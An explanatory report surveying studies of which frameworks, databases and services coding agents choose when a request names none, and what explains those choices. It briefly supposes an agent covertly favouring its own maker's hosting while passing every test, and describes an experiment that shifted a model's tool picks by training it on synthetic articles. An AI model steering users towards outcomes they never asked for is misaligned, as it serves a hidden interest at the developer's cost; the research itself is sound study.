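# What coding agents' choices of tools and frameworks reveal about their objectives, and how to measure those choices

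## What does it mean for a coding agent to choose its own tools?

A coding agent is a large language model running inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent writes or changes code to fulfill it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are well-known examples. Developers build applications largely from existing parts, such as a database, a payment service or a set of ready-made buttons and menus, and most of these parts have several competing suppliers.

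Developers often ask coding agents for a feature without saying which product to use. If a developer asks an agent to "add caching" and doesn't choose a caching product, the agent chooses one. Researchers have begun to count which products agents choose, but it is harder to tell whether a pattern of choices reveals something the agent is aiming for or only a habit it acquired in training. Answering that requires knowing how the agent comes to choose a product.

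### The agent loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness." The harness is the program around the model. It sends the model instructions, offers it actions, enforces permissions and runs the loop that ties these together.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or install anything. It can, however, request an action, such as listing the files in a folder, in a format that the harness recognises. As Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the harness in Codex CLI then runs the command, appends the output to the text it had already sent, and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user instead of requesting another action.

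In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a small repair takes four passes. The model first requests a test run, which returns three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports that they pass. Engineers also call these actions "tools", but here a tool is a product or package that ends up in the developer's project, and an action is something a harness lets a model do.

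Harnesses differ in how much they leave to the model. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines, offers a single action, running a shell command, while Barbaste and colleagues count 43 actions in Claude Code. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared thirteen open-source agents and found nine in which the model selects its own next action throughout. In Aider, at the other extreme, the user chooses the files and the model only writes edits, though it can still decide which library those edits import.

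### One request, from prompt to package

The request "i need a database, what should i use" comes from *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), a survey of 2,430 responses from Claude Code. Its publisher, Amplifying, has a commercial interest in the subject. The firm sells makers of developer tools measurements of how often agents choose their products, and playbooks for getting chosen more often (Amplifying, 2026).

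One of the projects in the survey was TaskFlow, a basic project management web application written in TypeScript with the Next.js framework. In the example answer, the agent recommends PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and Drizzle, a library for querying databases from TypeScript. It then installs Drizzle's package, writes a schema (the layout of the tables) and configures the connection. In a second answer to the same prompt, on Amplifying's *PostgreSQL* page, the agent also starts with PostgreSQL but then turns to Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, and installs Supabase's package instead of Drizzle's.

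Both answers are abbreviated. With the ordinary workings of the loop filled in, the decisions fall at these points:

1. Before the model receives the request, the harness adds text of its own: general instructions, a description of the available actions, any notes that the developer keeps in the project for agents. The harness's makers and the developer took these decisions earlier, perhaps months earlier.
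2. The model looks around the project, asks a question, or answers straight away. In the survey, 136 responses asked for clarification and gave no identifiable pick.
3. It settles on a technology. PostgreSQL won here; SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, was a live alternative.
4. It settles who will run the database, or leaves that for later. The second answer chose Supabase. The first, as printed, names no host.
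5. It settles how the application's code will talk to the database: through Drizzle in one case, through Supabase's own library in the other.
6. It proposes a command to install the package, and the harness runs it, blocks it or asks the user. This step contains a small choice of its own, since the second answer used pnpm, one of several programs that install JavaScript packages. After a refusal the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic, so the package that finally arrives may have been a second choice.
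7. It writes the remaining code, tests it or doesn't, and stops.

Researchers also make a choice when they record what the agent picked. Ong and Vikati reduce each response in most categories to one "primary" tool, which a separate run of Claude Code extracts. They recorded the first answer as a pick of Drizzle, in the database library category, although the user had asked for a database and the answer named PostgreSQL first. They present the second answer as an example of a PostgreSQL pick, although the package installed was Supabase's. Either label is defensible, but a single request involved at least three product decisions, and a table of picks records only one of them.

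### The kinds of choice

Published lists of these decisions tend to include only things one can import or buy. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) names programming languages, libraries, services and APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another). *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) groups languages, frameworks and third-party libraries as a technology stack. For coding agents, the list should also include custom builds and ways of working.

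The programming language is the broadest choice, and an existing project nearly always has one already. A library is a package of ready-made code that the application calls for a particular job, as TaskFlow calls Drizzle. A framework supplies the skeleton of the application and calls the developer's code. Replacing Next.js would therefore mean rewriting much of TaskFlow, whereas replacing Drizzle would mean rewriting the parts that touch the database. A paid service runs on another company's computers and usually requires an account, even if it has a free tier, so choosing one commits the developer to a supplier as well as to code.

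In a custom build, the agent writes the feature itself instead of using an existing product or library. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a July 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's model Fable 5, gives an example. When asked to add caching (storing recent results so the application doesn't have to fetch them again) to a Python project, the agent wrote a small cache in the application's own memory. It mentioned Redis, the established caching product, as a replacement once the application ran as several processes. A count of installed packages would miss this decision.

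An agent's way of working includes whether it asks before acting, how much of the project it reads, and whether it runs the tests. These choices may leave no trace in the finished code, so researchers need the transcript to study them.

### What "unconstrained" leaves in place

In this field, a choice is called unconstrained when the prompt names no tool. Many other things still narrow the choice before the model writes anything.

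The most obvious limit on an agent's choice is the repository, meaning the project's folder of code and its history. Ong and Vikati concede that some of their picks are tautological, such as the web framework FastAPI for a project already built on FastAPI. They ran their prompts on new projects with little code, where an agent has more freedom than it would in an established project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents had proposed to public projects. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added one that the project did not already depend on. Twist and Zhang suggest that trouble installing packages may explain this better than deliberate caution does. Adding new packages seems to be a small part of an agent's work, and many of those added came from a few changes that set up entire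 projects.

The harness narrows the agent's choice further. Bolin explains that Codex CLI sends the model a description of its file and network permissions, the current folder and any developer instructions before the user's request. Claude Code opens every session with standing instructions, called a system prompt. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong quotes an instruction from that prompt to use existing libraries and never assume that a given library is available. This favours whatever the project already contains, though it names no product. A developer can leave the agent very little to choose by adding a line such as "Use Zustand for state" to the project's instruction file.

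An agent's environment also limits which tools it can choose. The cloud environment that Ong describes for OpenAI's Codex came with certain languages and database client libraries installed, and network access was off while the agent worked, so it could not download other packages. Ong had not measured how much this changes the agent's choices, so the effect is a reasonable guess. The Fable 5 follow-up gives a clearer example, in which the agent built a login system itself and explained that Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". If that explanation is accurate, the account requirement determined the agent's choice.

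### Disposition and objective

Suppose a woman takes the number 12 bus to work every weekday. She has a disposition to take it, meaning a stable tendency, whatever its cause, to choose a certain way in certain circumstances. We can use this disposition to predict what she will do tomorrow if the circumstances are similar. An objective is an outcome that someone or something steers towards, changing the means when circumstances change. Suppose the road is closed one morning and the bus runs somewhere else. If she walks to the station and catches a train, getting to work was her objective and the bus was a means to it. If she takes the number 12 anyway and ends up across town, the objective of getting to work did not determine her choice that morning.

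A disposition can come from an objective, habit, or a lack of alternatives. A longer record of behavior in ordinary circumstances would not show which of these produced it, so a test for an objective has to change the circumstances.

An agent that installs PostgreSQL in nine runs out of ten has a disposition of the same sort. The objective behind it, if there is one, could be to meet the user's need with as little set-up as possible, to get the code to pass a test, or to bring business to a particular vendor. Neither "disposition" nor "objective" implies that the agent is conscious or wants anything as a person does. Ong and Vikati call their survey a "revealed-preference study", using the economists' term for a preference inferred from what someone chooses rather than what they say. That description is fair as long as readers don't take it to imply an objective.

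Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that when it says "Claude" chooses something, it means the model. The choice we observe, however, comes from the model and the harness together, working in a particular project, so it may not reflect the model's disposition alone. The same model might choose differently in another harness.

### Six explanations for one pick

Say an agent picks PostgreSQL for TaskFlow. Any of the following could explain it:

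- Fit to the task: TaskFlow has users, teams and tasks that refer to one another, PostgreSQL handles such data well, and a competent engineer might well have picked it too.
- Frequency in training data: the model met PostgreSQL more often than its competitors in the text and code it learned from, and it reproduces the common answer.
- Post-training: in the later stage of training, where developers reward a model for completed tasks or for answers that people like, answers with PostgreSQL in them happened to earn more reward.
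- Harness instructions: something in the standing instructions, or in the descriptions of the available actions, points towards PostgreSQL.
- Surroundings: the project already contains settings for a PostgreSQL database, or the machine has the necessary software installed and lacks the alternatives.
- An objective: the agent is steering towards some outcome, and PostgreSQL serves it.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that their data cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in training data, and the two may be hard to separate even in principle. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* argues that teams selecting a technology should consider how well a model writes code for it. On that view, if long exposure to PostgreSQL makes a model better at using it, PostgreSQL's frequency in training data is part of what makes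 it a good fit. Fit and objective also overlap, since an agent that aims to give the user a working application will often pick the tool that fits. The suspicious choices are those that serve an outcome the user never asked for.

### Who cares what an agent picks

An agent's choices matter to developers because they tend to let those choices stand. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who asks for "a database", for example, leaves Claude to choose which one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced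 users give it even more freedom. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions default to a mode in which, Anthropic explains, a second program blocks risky actions and the user does not have to approve each one. Claude can therefore add a new package to a project before anyone knows about it.

Vendors can gain or lose customers through an agent's choices. Ong and Vikati warn that a product the agent passes over is "invisible to a growing share of new projects". Their firm sells a remedy for this, and their survey measured picks in four test projects, not sales. Still, an agent's pick, unlike an ordinary recommendation, goes straight into working code, and each feature built on it makes it harder to replace.

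Safety researchers also use this data, but to learn what agents aim at. Tool choices are useful for this because they are frequent, easy to record, and usually have several acceptable answers, so an agent could favour one vendor for years without causing a visible fault. For example, an agent that favoured its own maker's hosting service could deliver an application that passed every test but cost its owner more each month than it would on an equivalent service.

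## What do agents pick when nobody names a tool?

The best-documented answer comes from Ong and Vikati's February 2026 survey of Claude Code, which published its prompts and raw responses. They chose 20 categories of tool, such as databases, payments and email, and wrote five differently phrased prompts for each. They ran the prompts in four small projects: TaskFlow; DataPipeline, a data-processing service written in Python; InvoiceTracker, an invoicing application that runs in the browser with no server of its own; and deployctl, a command-line program. Some categories don't apply to some projects (deployctl doesn't need a payment page), which left 270 combinations of prompt and project. Three of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, answered each combination three times, for a total of 2,430 responses. Ong and Vikati restored the project to its original state after each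 response so it couldn't influence the next.

They could identify a pick in 2,073 responses, and their percentages are mostly shares of those picks.

### Monopolies and open contests

In a few categories, Claude Code almost always chose the same tool. For automated testing and release, it chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 picks (94%) and never chose the established competitors GitLab CI, CircleCI or Jenkins. It chose Stripe in 64 of 70 payment picks (91%), and the other six were mock payment screens that it wrote for InvoiceTracker. For ready-made interface components, it chose shadcn/ui in 90% of picks. For hosting, it always chose Vercel, the company behind the Next.js framework, in TaskFlow and InvoiceTracker.

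More often, the favorite had real competition. Sentry, which records errors in running applications, got 63% of the picks in its category. The email service Resend also got 63%, and PostgreSQL got 58% of database picks. Some categories had no clear favorite. For live updates, such as a task board that changes while colleagues edit it, the most common choice was a custom build, at only 21%. For background jobs, BullMQ got 14 of 55 picks and Inngest got 13.

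Claude Code was also least consistent in the categories with no clear favorite. When the same model received the same prompt in the same project three times, it picked the same tool every time in 73% of cases. The rate was 93% for automatic testing and release, and 40% for live updates. A developer who asks twice for live updates may well get two different tools, so a single answer in that category is weak evidence of the agent's disposition.

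### The same request in different projects

The overall percentages hide a good deal, because the winner often changes with the project. These are the leading picks for five kinds of request, with each one's share of the picks in that project:

| Request | TaskFlow (Next.js) | DataPipeline (Python) | InvoiceTracker (React) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel, 100% | Railway, 82% | Vercel, 100% |
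| Database | PostgreSQL, 90% | PostgreSQL, 77% | Supabase, 70% |
| Login | NextAuth.js, 91% | Custom build, 100% | Custom build, 44% |
| File storage | Vercel Blob, 48% | Local disk, 65% | Amazon S3, 38% |
| Email | Resend, 88% | Custom build, 43% | Resend, 59% |

Agents picked Amazon S3 most often for file storage overall, at 33%, but it led in only one of three projects. Among libraries for querying databases, SQLModel came first overall and Drizzle second, although the two never compete because SQLModel works only in Python and Drizzle only in JavaScript and TypeScript.

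Most of these differences make engineering sense. InvoiceTracker has no server, for example, so Supabase suits it by supplying a database, logins and file storage together. For logins, Claude Code nearly always installed a library in TaskFlow, where NextAuth.js exists for that purpose, and always wrote the system itself in DataPipeline. Whether it installs or builds seems to depend partly on whether the framework has a standard tool for the job. A few tools, including GitHub Actions and Sentry, were the top picks in their categories in all four projects.

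### How often agents write the feature themselves

Custom builds made up 252 of the 2,073 picks, or about 12%. Claude Code adopted something ready-made in most of the rest, so Ong and Vikati overstate the result when they summarize it as "agents build, not buy". As they point out, custom builds also outnumber the picks for any single product, but custom builds are counted across 12 categories, while products mostly compete in one.

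Feature flags and logins accounted for 107 of the 252. Feature flags are switches that turn part of an application on or off, often for only some users. Companies such as LaunchDarkly sell them as a service, but in 55 of 80 identifiable picks (69%), Claude Code wrote a configuration file and a few functions to read it. Those 55 are only 41% of all feature-flag responses, since many responses contained no clear pick, often because the agent had asked a question first.

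Ong and Vikati reread 50 of the custom builds and judged about 80% of them genuine. If that rate held for all the custom builds, roughly 200 would be genuine, or a tenth of all picks.

### Claude Code against Codex

The February survey covers one maker's models in that maker's own harness. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) added a second agent. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, received the same 60 prompts across 12 categories, of which only feature flags was also in the February survey. The study used five projects, including one in Go and one in Ruby on Rails. Each agent answered everything three times, producing 1,470 responses and 1,452 identifiable picks.

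The two agents had the same top pick in 7 of the 12 categories. That pick was a custom build for feature flags, image processing, content management, password and key storage, rate limiting (capping how many requests a user can make) and role-based permissions. For the seventh category, log collection, it was Grafana.

The "7 of 12" count overstates how much the agents agree, because two agents that each write their own code haven't agreed on a product and may not have written similar code. The top choice often had a small share, too. In content management, custom builds came first for Codex with just 24% of responses. The agents did agree on some specific libraries, which the overall result doesn't show. In the Rails project, both mostly chose Pundit for permissions and Rack::Attack for rate limiting (Codex 80% and Claude Code 73% in both cases). As with logins in the February survey, the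 agents installed a library where the framework had a well-known one.

Where the agents differed, part of the difference followed two cloud companies. Codex leaned towards Cloudflare and Claude Code towards Vercel:

| Product and purpose | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers (running code close to users) | 49% | 9% |
| Vercel Edge (running code close to users) | 7% | 24% |
| Cloudflare Images (image processing) | 22% | 0% |
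| Vercel Cron (scheduled tasks) | 20% | 23% |

Codex's lean is clearer because it appears by wide margins in two categories. Claude Code's lean towards Vercel comes almost entirely from Vercel Edge, which it picked in about 11 of 45 responses, compared with about 3 of 45 for Codex. The project also explains some of this lean. Claude Code favored Vercel Edge in the Next.js project, whose framework Vercel makes, but most often picked Cloudflare Workers in the React project. Ong treats the leans as patterns and doesn't claim a cause. He is similarly cautious about the gaps for Statsig, which OpenAI had acquired, and Bun, which Anthropic had acquired.

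Custom builds made up 33% of Claude Code's picks in this comparison and 28% of Codex's. In February, the same model, Opus 4.6, had built its own solution in only about 14% of its picks. The questions were different then, which matters because permissions and rate limiting are small enough to write in one sitting, whereas few people would write their own payment processor. Ong also counted a response as a custom build whenever the agent wrote working code for the feature, even if its explanation named a product. At least one of Codex's custom builds came from a session in which a blocked network prevented it from installing a library. Each agent's custom-build rate therefore applies only to a given set of requests under given conditions.

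### Different developers, different prompts

Both surveys used short questions in nearly empty projects. Armature, a start-up, tried to account for the different ways developers brief an agent by inventing four kinds of developer. "Vibe-coders" describe only a symptom, such as payments that keep failing. Junior engineers name the result they want and the kind of product they need. Senior engineers list specific requirements, and enterprise engineers add rules about compliance and purchasing. Pinggy, which itself sells a developer tool, describes the study in *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026).

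With these four personas, the prompts came to 1,163 versions, which Armature ran in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash played the developer and answered the agent during each session. Another Gemini model checked the sessions afterwards and recorded which vendor the agent had chosen. Pinggy gives the number of projects as 75 in one place and 51 in another, while Enterprise DNA's shorter account gives 75.

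Armature ran 16,893 sessions but published results from fewer than a third of them (5,292). Pinggy doesn't explain how Armature selected these. If Armature tended to drop sessions without a clear vendor, for instance, the published custom-build rates would be too low.

All three agents picked the same vendor for the same task in 42% of cases. When asked to add a voice assistant, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor chose Vapi. Other categories had clear favorites. The agents again chose Stripe in about nine in ten payment picks, and they chose Amazon S3 in 45% of file storage picks.

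Armature's top database was Neon, with 66%, while Ong and Vikati's was PostgreSQL. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Neon is a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Armature recorded vendors, while Ong and Vikati recorded whatever the answer chiefly recommended, which was often a technology with no host named. The same choice by an agent could therefore be recorded as Neon in one study and PostgreSQL in the other.

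Claude Code wrote the feature itself in 19% of applicable sessions, against roughly 10% for Codex and Cursor. Ong's comparison found a difference in the same direction, but a much smaller one, 33% against 28%. Pinggy names the Gemini models that played the developer and the judge, but not the models inside the agents, so it is hard to tell whether the models, the harnesses or the tasks explain the wider gap. I trust the finding that Claude Code writes features itself somewhat more often than Codex, but not the ratio.

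Armature, like Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's surveys, has a commercial interest in its results. In the words Pinggy quotes, Armature "sells growth services to dev tools" and regards the study as part of its work on influencing coding agents' choices. According to the company description in Altss' *Armature*, the firm offers to measure clients against their competitors so that the clients "remain the preferred platform for agents to use". Both firms gain if vendors believe that agents' picks matter and that a vendor can change them. That is a reason to be wary of headlines and unpublished sessions, though it doesn't give either firm an obvious reason to favor Stripe.

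### Newer models, and the same questions in Chinese

An agreement rate of 42% is hard to interpret without knowing how often each agent repeats its own picks. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, measured this for a different set of agents. In July they put 60 questions to Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and to two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each in its own maker's harness. In English, any two of the agents gave the same top pick 59% to 63% of the time, and all three did so 47% of the time. But when they ran everything a second time, Claude Code repeated its top pick in only 79% of cases, Kimi in 70% and GLM in 65%. GLM's top pick changed between runs almost as often as it differed from Claude Code's. Much of the apparent difference between agents may therefore be run-to-run variation, and the same could be true of Armature's three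 agents.

The survey's main purpose was to compare agents' picks when the same questions were asked in English and in Chinese. Ong and Vikati chose categories in which a Chinese company offers a serious alternative, and no prompt mentioned China. When asked in English, each agent picked vendors that mainly serve the Chinese market less than 2% of the time. When asked in Chinese, Claude Code picked them 20% of the time, Kimi 26% and GLM 31%. The top pick differed between languages in 30% of Claude Code's paired answers, 47% of Kimi's and 61% of GLM's.

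The language of a prompt, like the choice of project, can change which tool an agent picks. Agents asked for a service to send text messages usually chose Twilio when the prompt was in English, but often chose or added Aliyun SMS when it was in Chinese. They seem to have taken the language as a clue about who would use the application. In their answers, they pointed out that Google's notification service doesn't reach Android phones in China and that Chinese customers pay with Alipay. They often kept the Western product and added a second recommendation for users in China.

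Amplifying also repeated its February prompts with Fable 5 in July, collecting 810 responses. GitHub Actions and Stripe now accounted for every pick in their categories, and the most-picked tool stayed the same in 13 of the 19 categories compared. Custom builds rose to 21% of picks, continuing an increase across successive Claude models.

The rise in custom builds doesn't necessarily mean that stronger models are worse at using libraries. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight models each received an established library, with a short instruction to use it and write little code. More capable models made more use of the library, though in 24% of trials the agent never opened it. Using a supplied library well is a different skill from deciding to look for one, and a model could get better at using libraries while looking for them less often.

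A more recent test suggests that an agent's own platform can determine several choices at once. In October, Amplifying reported that OpenAI's agent Dots builds applications on OpenAI's platform by default, with Cloudflare underneath, instead of assembling separate services.

### What agents add to real projects

All of these surveys use staged requests. Public code shows what agents do when developers have their own reasons for asking. Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add packages there, though the rate varies by language. Agents added a new package in only nine of the 7,480 sets of changes they proposed to TypeScript and JavaScript projects, compared with 200 of 7,190 for Python and 120 of 1,983 for C#. The TypeScript and JavaScript figure looks oddly low, and Twist and Zhang acknowledge that their method, which searches fragments of changed files for certain patterns, can miss cases.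 They also studied only established projects, each with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark).

The packages that agents did add were mainly for testing and other development work, not for the running application. Among imports of external libraries, the testing tool Vitest ranked second in TypeScript and its counterpart pytest ranked first in Python. Each also came first in its part of the February survey. The import counts only weakly confirm the survey result, because an agent in an established project usually imports the testing library that is already there, so the counts partly reflect the choices of earlier human developers.

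A larger source, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), dated December, attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests (saved changes and proposed changes) on public GitHub to coding agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. However, it doesn't count which libraries the agents chose. React and Next.js together accounted for more of the sampled agent work than the next ten frameworks combined, but this shows where developers use agents, and the agents may not have chosen the framework. Comparisons between agents are also uneven, because Claude Code signs its work by default, while Codex work on a developer's own machine leaves no public mark.

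### Older models and the pull of Python

Before these surveys, researchers studied the same question in models that answered a single prompt, without a harness or a project. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released before 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. Most of the researchers work at universities, and others work at GitHub and the telecoms company BT.

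Their first experiment used 525 small Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the library used in the reference solution. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. These choices weren't necessarily mistakes, because a task can have more than one good solution. The prompt also told the models to use some external library, which may have encouraged them to use NumPy, although the researchers saw similar preferences when they softened the instruction. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, and these tended to be old. When asked to start a web server project, the models used Flask, released in 2010, in 88% of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

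To test the choice of programming language, Twist and colleagues picked five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit because speed or close control of the machine mattered, such as a low-latency trading platform and a library for running tasks in parallel. They asked each of eight models to start each project 100 times. Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 pairings of model and project (58%), and JavaScript led in eight. No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors, though it would have been an obvious candidate for several of the projects.

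Newer work only partly confirms these findings. Agents' preference for older libraries has weakened, and in web development it may have reversed. In the February survey, Claude Code never picked Redux, for years a standard way to manage an application's data in React, and usually chose the newer Zustand. It picked Vitest 101 times and the older Jest seven times. Agents also seem to use a wider range of libraries in practice, since Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 external ones in agents' changes to public projects. But that count covers 1,832 projects with their own existing dependencies, so it isn't fairly comparable with results from 525 short exercises. Agents clearly still have a narrow set of favorites in some categories, such as Stripe for payments.

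The preference for Python is harder to check because Amplifying's projects and the public ones that Twist and Zhang examined already have a language when the agent starts work. To repeat the older experiment, someone would have to give a current agent an empty folder and ask it for a trading platform.

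## Why do agents pick these tools?

Counting how often agents pick each tool doesn't show why they pick it. To find a cause, researchers have to change one thing, such as the training data or the project, and see whether the picks change too. A few experiments do this well, but mostly with systems simpler than coding agents. For coding agents, much of the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once.

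### Frequency in training data

The most common explanation is that models pick the tools that appeared most often in their training data. Ong calls training data the biggest driver of agents' choices. As evidence, he points out that Claude Code gave the same answer about 76% of the time when a request was rephrased in the February survey. This shows that wording has a limited effect, but the model's post-training, the system prompt and the project also stayed the same, and any of them could have kept the answers stable.

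Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested how well models write code in popular and unpopular languages. They gave five models 3,011 puzzles from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and asked them to solve each one in nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 80% of the puzzles on its first attempt in Python, but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, which have far less public code. Most of its failed programs in those two languages didn't compile, meaning they broke the language's basic rules and couldn't run. Since the puzzles were the same in every language, the most likely explanation is that the model had seen too little Erlang and Racket.

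The "Matthew effect" of the title is a cycle that makes popular languages more popular. Models give better help with these languages, so more developers use them, and their code becomes training data for the next models. In this experiment, though, the disadvantage fell mainly on very rare languages. DeepSeek-V3 solved 77% of the puzzles in Go and 71% in Rust, although GitHub hosts only about a quarter as many well-starred projects in Go as in Python, and even fewer in Rust. Once a language has a moderate amount of public code, adding more may do little to improve performance, at least for a strong model.

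Gu and colleagues also had three coding assistants build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library management system, on six stacks. The experimenter pasted error messages back into the chat but gave no other help. The assistants usually finished in one to three attempts with React and Express or with Django. They often needed more than five attempts, or never finished, with SolidJS and Actix, a newer combination that uses Rust.

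However, the prompts told the assistants which stack to use, and in a further set of eight specialized tasks the instruction was "must use exactly this". The experiment therefore shows which stacks the models are good at using, not which they favor, although Gu and colleagues write that the models "disproportionately favored" solutions in Python and JavaScript.

A model's skill with a tool could still influence how often it picks that tool. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, as saying that his team built the program on a stack the model already used well. People made that choice, but post-training could lead a model to choose in a similar way. If developers reward a model for working code, it will earn more reward with the tools it handles well, and it may pick them more often as a result. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

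Some evidence also suggests that models don't simply pick the tools that appear most often in their training data. In the February survey, Claude Code mentioned Redux 23 times but never picked it. Fable 5 named the email service SendGrid in 55% of its answers about email but never picked it. Frequency may better explain which tools a model mentions than which one it picks. Outsiders can't check this directly, because they don't know how often each tool appears in the training data. Anthropic (2026) describes the data for its recent model Sonnet 5.5 only as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, other datasets and sources such as text generated by other models.

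### What happens when researchers add exposure

The most direct test of exposure comes from a related problem, in which a model chooses an online service that it will call, rather than one to build into a project. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu et al., 2025) collected ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as five that forecast the weather, and prepared 100 requests for each group that any of the five could answer. It gave each model every request five times along with the services' descriptions, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

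The favoritism score is the share of picks that would have to move to a different service to make the split even. With five services, the score is 0% if each gets a fifth of the picks and 80% if one gets them all. The seven models scored between 25% and 37%. When no service in a group clearly dominated, the models tended to rely on the order of the list.

Blankenstein and colleagues then further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic articles about one service that identifies languages. The model picked the service 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% a third of the way through, and 12.8% at the end.

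This is good evidence that exposure alone can change what a model picks, because nothing else changed between the tests. But the effect levelled off early, and the service never reached the 20% that an even split would have given it. A coding agent might respond more strongly to exposure, since it usually has to recall its options from training, whereas Qwen was given all five.

The services' descriptions mattered more than their names. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text describing the services and their inputs, an average of 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks moved to other services. When they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each group, 34% moved. The swap reversed the two services' popularity in one group but changed almost nothing in another. The best single predictor of a pick was how closely a service's description resembled the request.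 But a statistical model using this and other features, such as the service's age and description length, explained less than 40% of the variation in picks.

A coding agent that reads documentation or searches the web before choosing may be just as sensitive to how vendors describe their products. This result applies less directly to an agent that answers from memory, because it doesn't see those descriptions when it chooses.

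### Harness and surroundings

An agent's picks could also come from the harness. Ong checked the published system prompts of Claude Code and Codex and found no preferred framework, database or host in either. Claude Code's prompt tells the model to use existing libraries, but a new project has few, so the model makes the choice. The Codex prompt mostly covers version control and tells the model to read the project's instruction files.

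A prompt can still affect picks without naming a product. For example, Claude Code's instruction never to assume that a library is available might encourage the agent to write a feature itself. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rewording the system prompt changed which services GPT-3.5 picked, drastically in some groups. Nobody appears to have tested the Claude Code instruction this way.

Other instructions name products. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 suggests Next.js, React, Tailwind, shadcn/ui, Zustand and Radix Themes for a web application's front end. Developers can copy such a list into a project's instruction file, which the agent reads before every task. Vendors such as Vercel also write instructions. Vercel publishes a package of more than 40 rules for React projects, which a developer can add to Claude Code, Codex or Cursor with one command. If an agent follows these rules,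 its choices reflect Vercel's advice at least as much as the model's disposition.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a study plan, proposes to test the effect of instruction files directly. The study would tell agents to use an external library without saying which, then record how often they pick each one. It would look for a favorite that gets more than half the picks and stays the same across two agents and two languages. Blankenstein and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral result, but this study won't, because real libraries are rarely equally suitable.

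The project itself is the best-documented influence on which tools an agent picks, as the February survey showed. In Amplifying's Fable 5 survey, the agent again mostly picked Resend for email in the Next.js project and mostly wrote its own email code in the Python project. Amplifying's explanation is that Next.js applications often run on hosting that starts code briefly for each request and can't keep a connection to a mail server open, while a Python server can. If so, the agent chose what suited each project, and an engineer might have made the same two choices.

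In public projects, too, agents import packages that are customary for the language. Twist and Zhang found many Kubernetes packages, which are used to manage servers, in agents' Go code, and many Microsoft-related libraries in their C# code. They take this as a sign that agents are aware of each language's ecosystem. But as with the testing libraries, the agents may only have followed earlier developers' choices.

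### Newer Claude models write more themselves

The project and the prompts can't explain why different models give different answers to the same request in the same project. For its Fable 5 report, Amplifying compared five Claude models on the prompts from the February survey. The training cutoffs in this table come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, or from a later version of that page for the last two models. The custom-build figures are shares of identifiable picks.

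| Model | Training cutoff | Survey run | Custom builds, all categories | Custom builds, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | February 2026 | 11.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

Amplifying illustrates the change with the prompt "add caching" in the Python project. Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, with a cache in the application's own memory as a fallback, and stopped to ask for permission to edit the files. Fable 5 wrote only the in-memory cache, tested it and reported that it was finished. The labels "Redis" and "custom build" make the two answers look more different than they are, since both included an in-memory cache. However, only Sonnet 4.5's answer would have added a new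 product to the project.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have the same training cutoff and choose custom builds at nearly the same rate. They made the same choice between building and adopting in 95% of the 248 prompts that Amplifying compared. Amplifying concludes that building first is "a property of the generation, not a quirk of one model".

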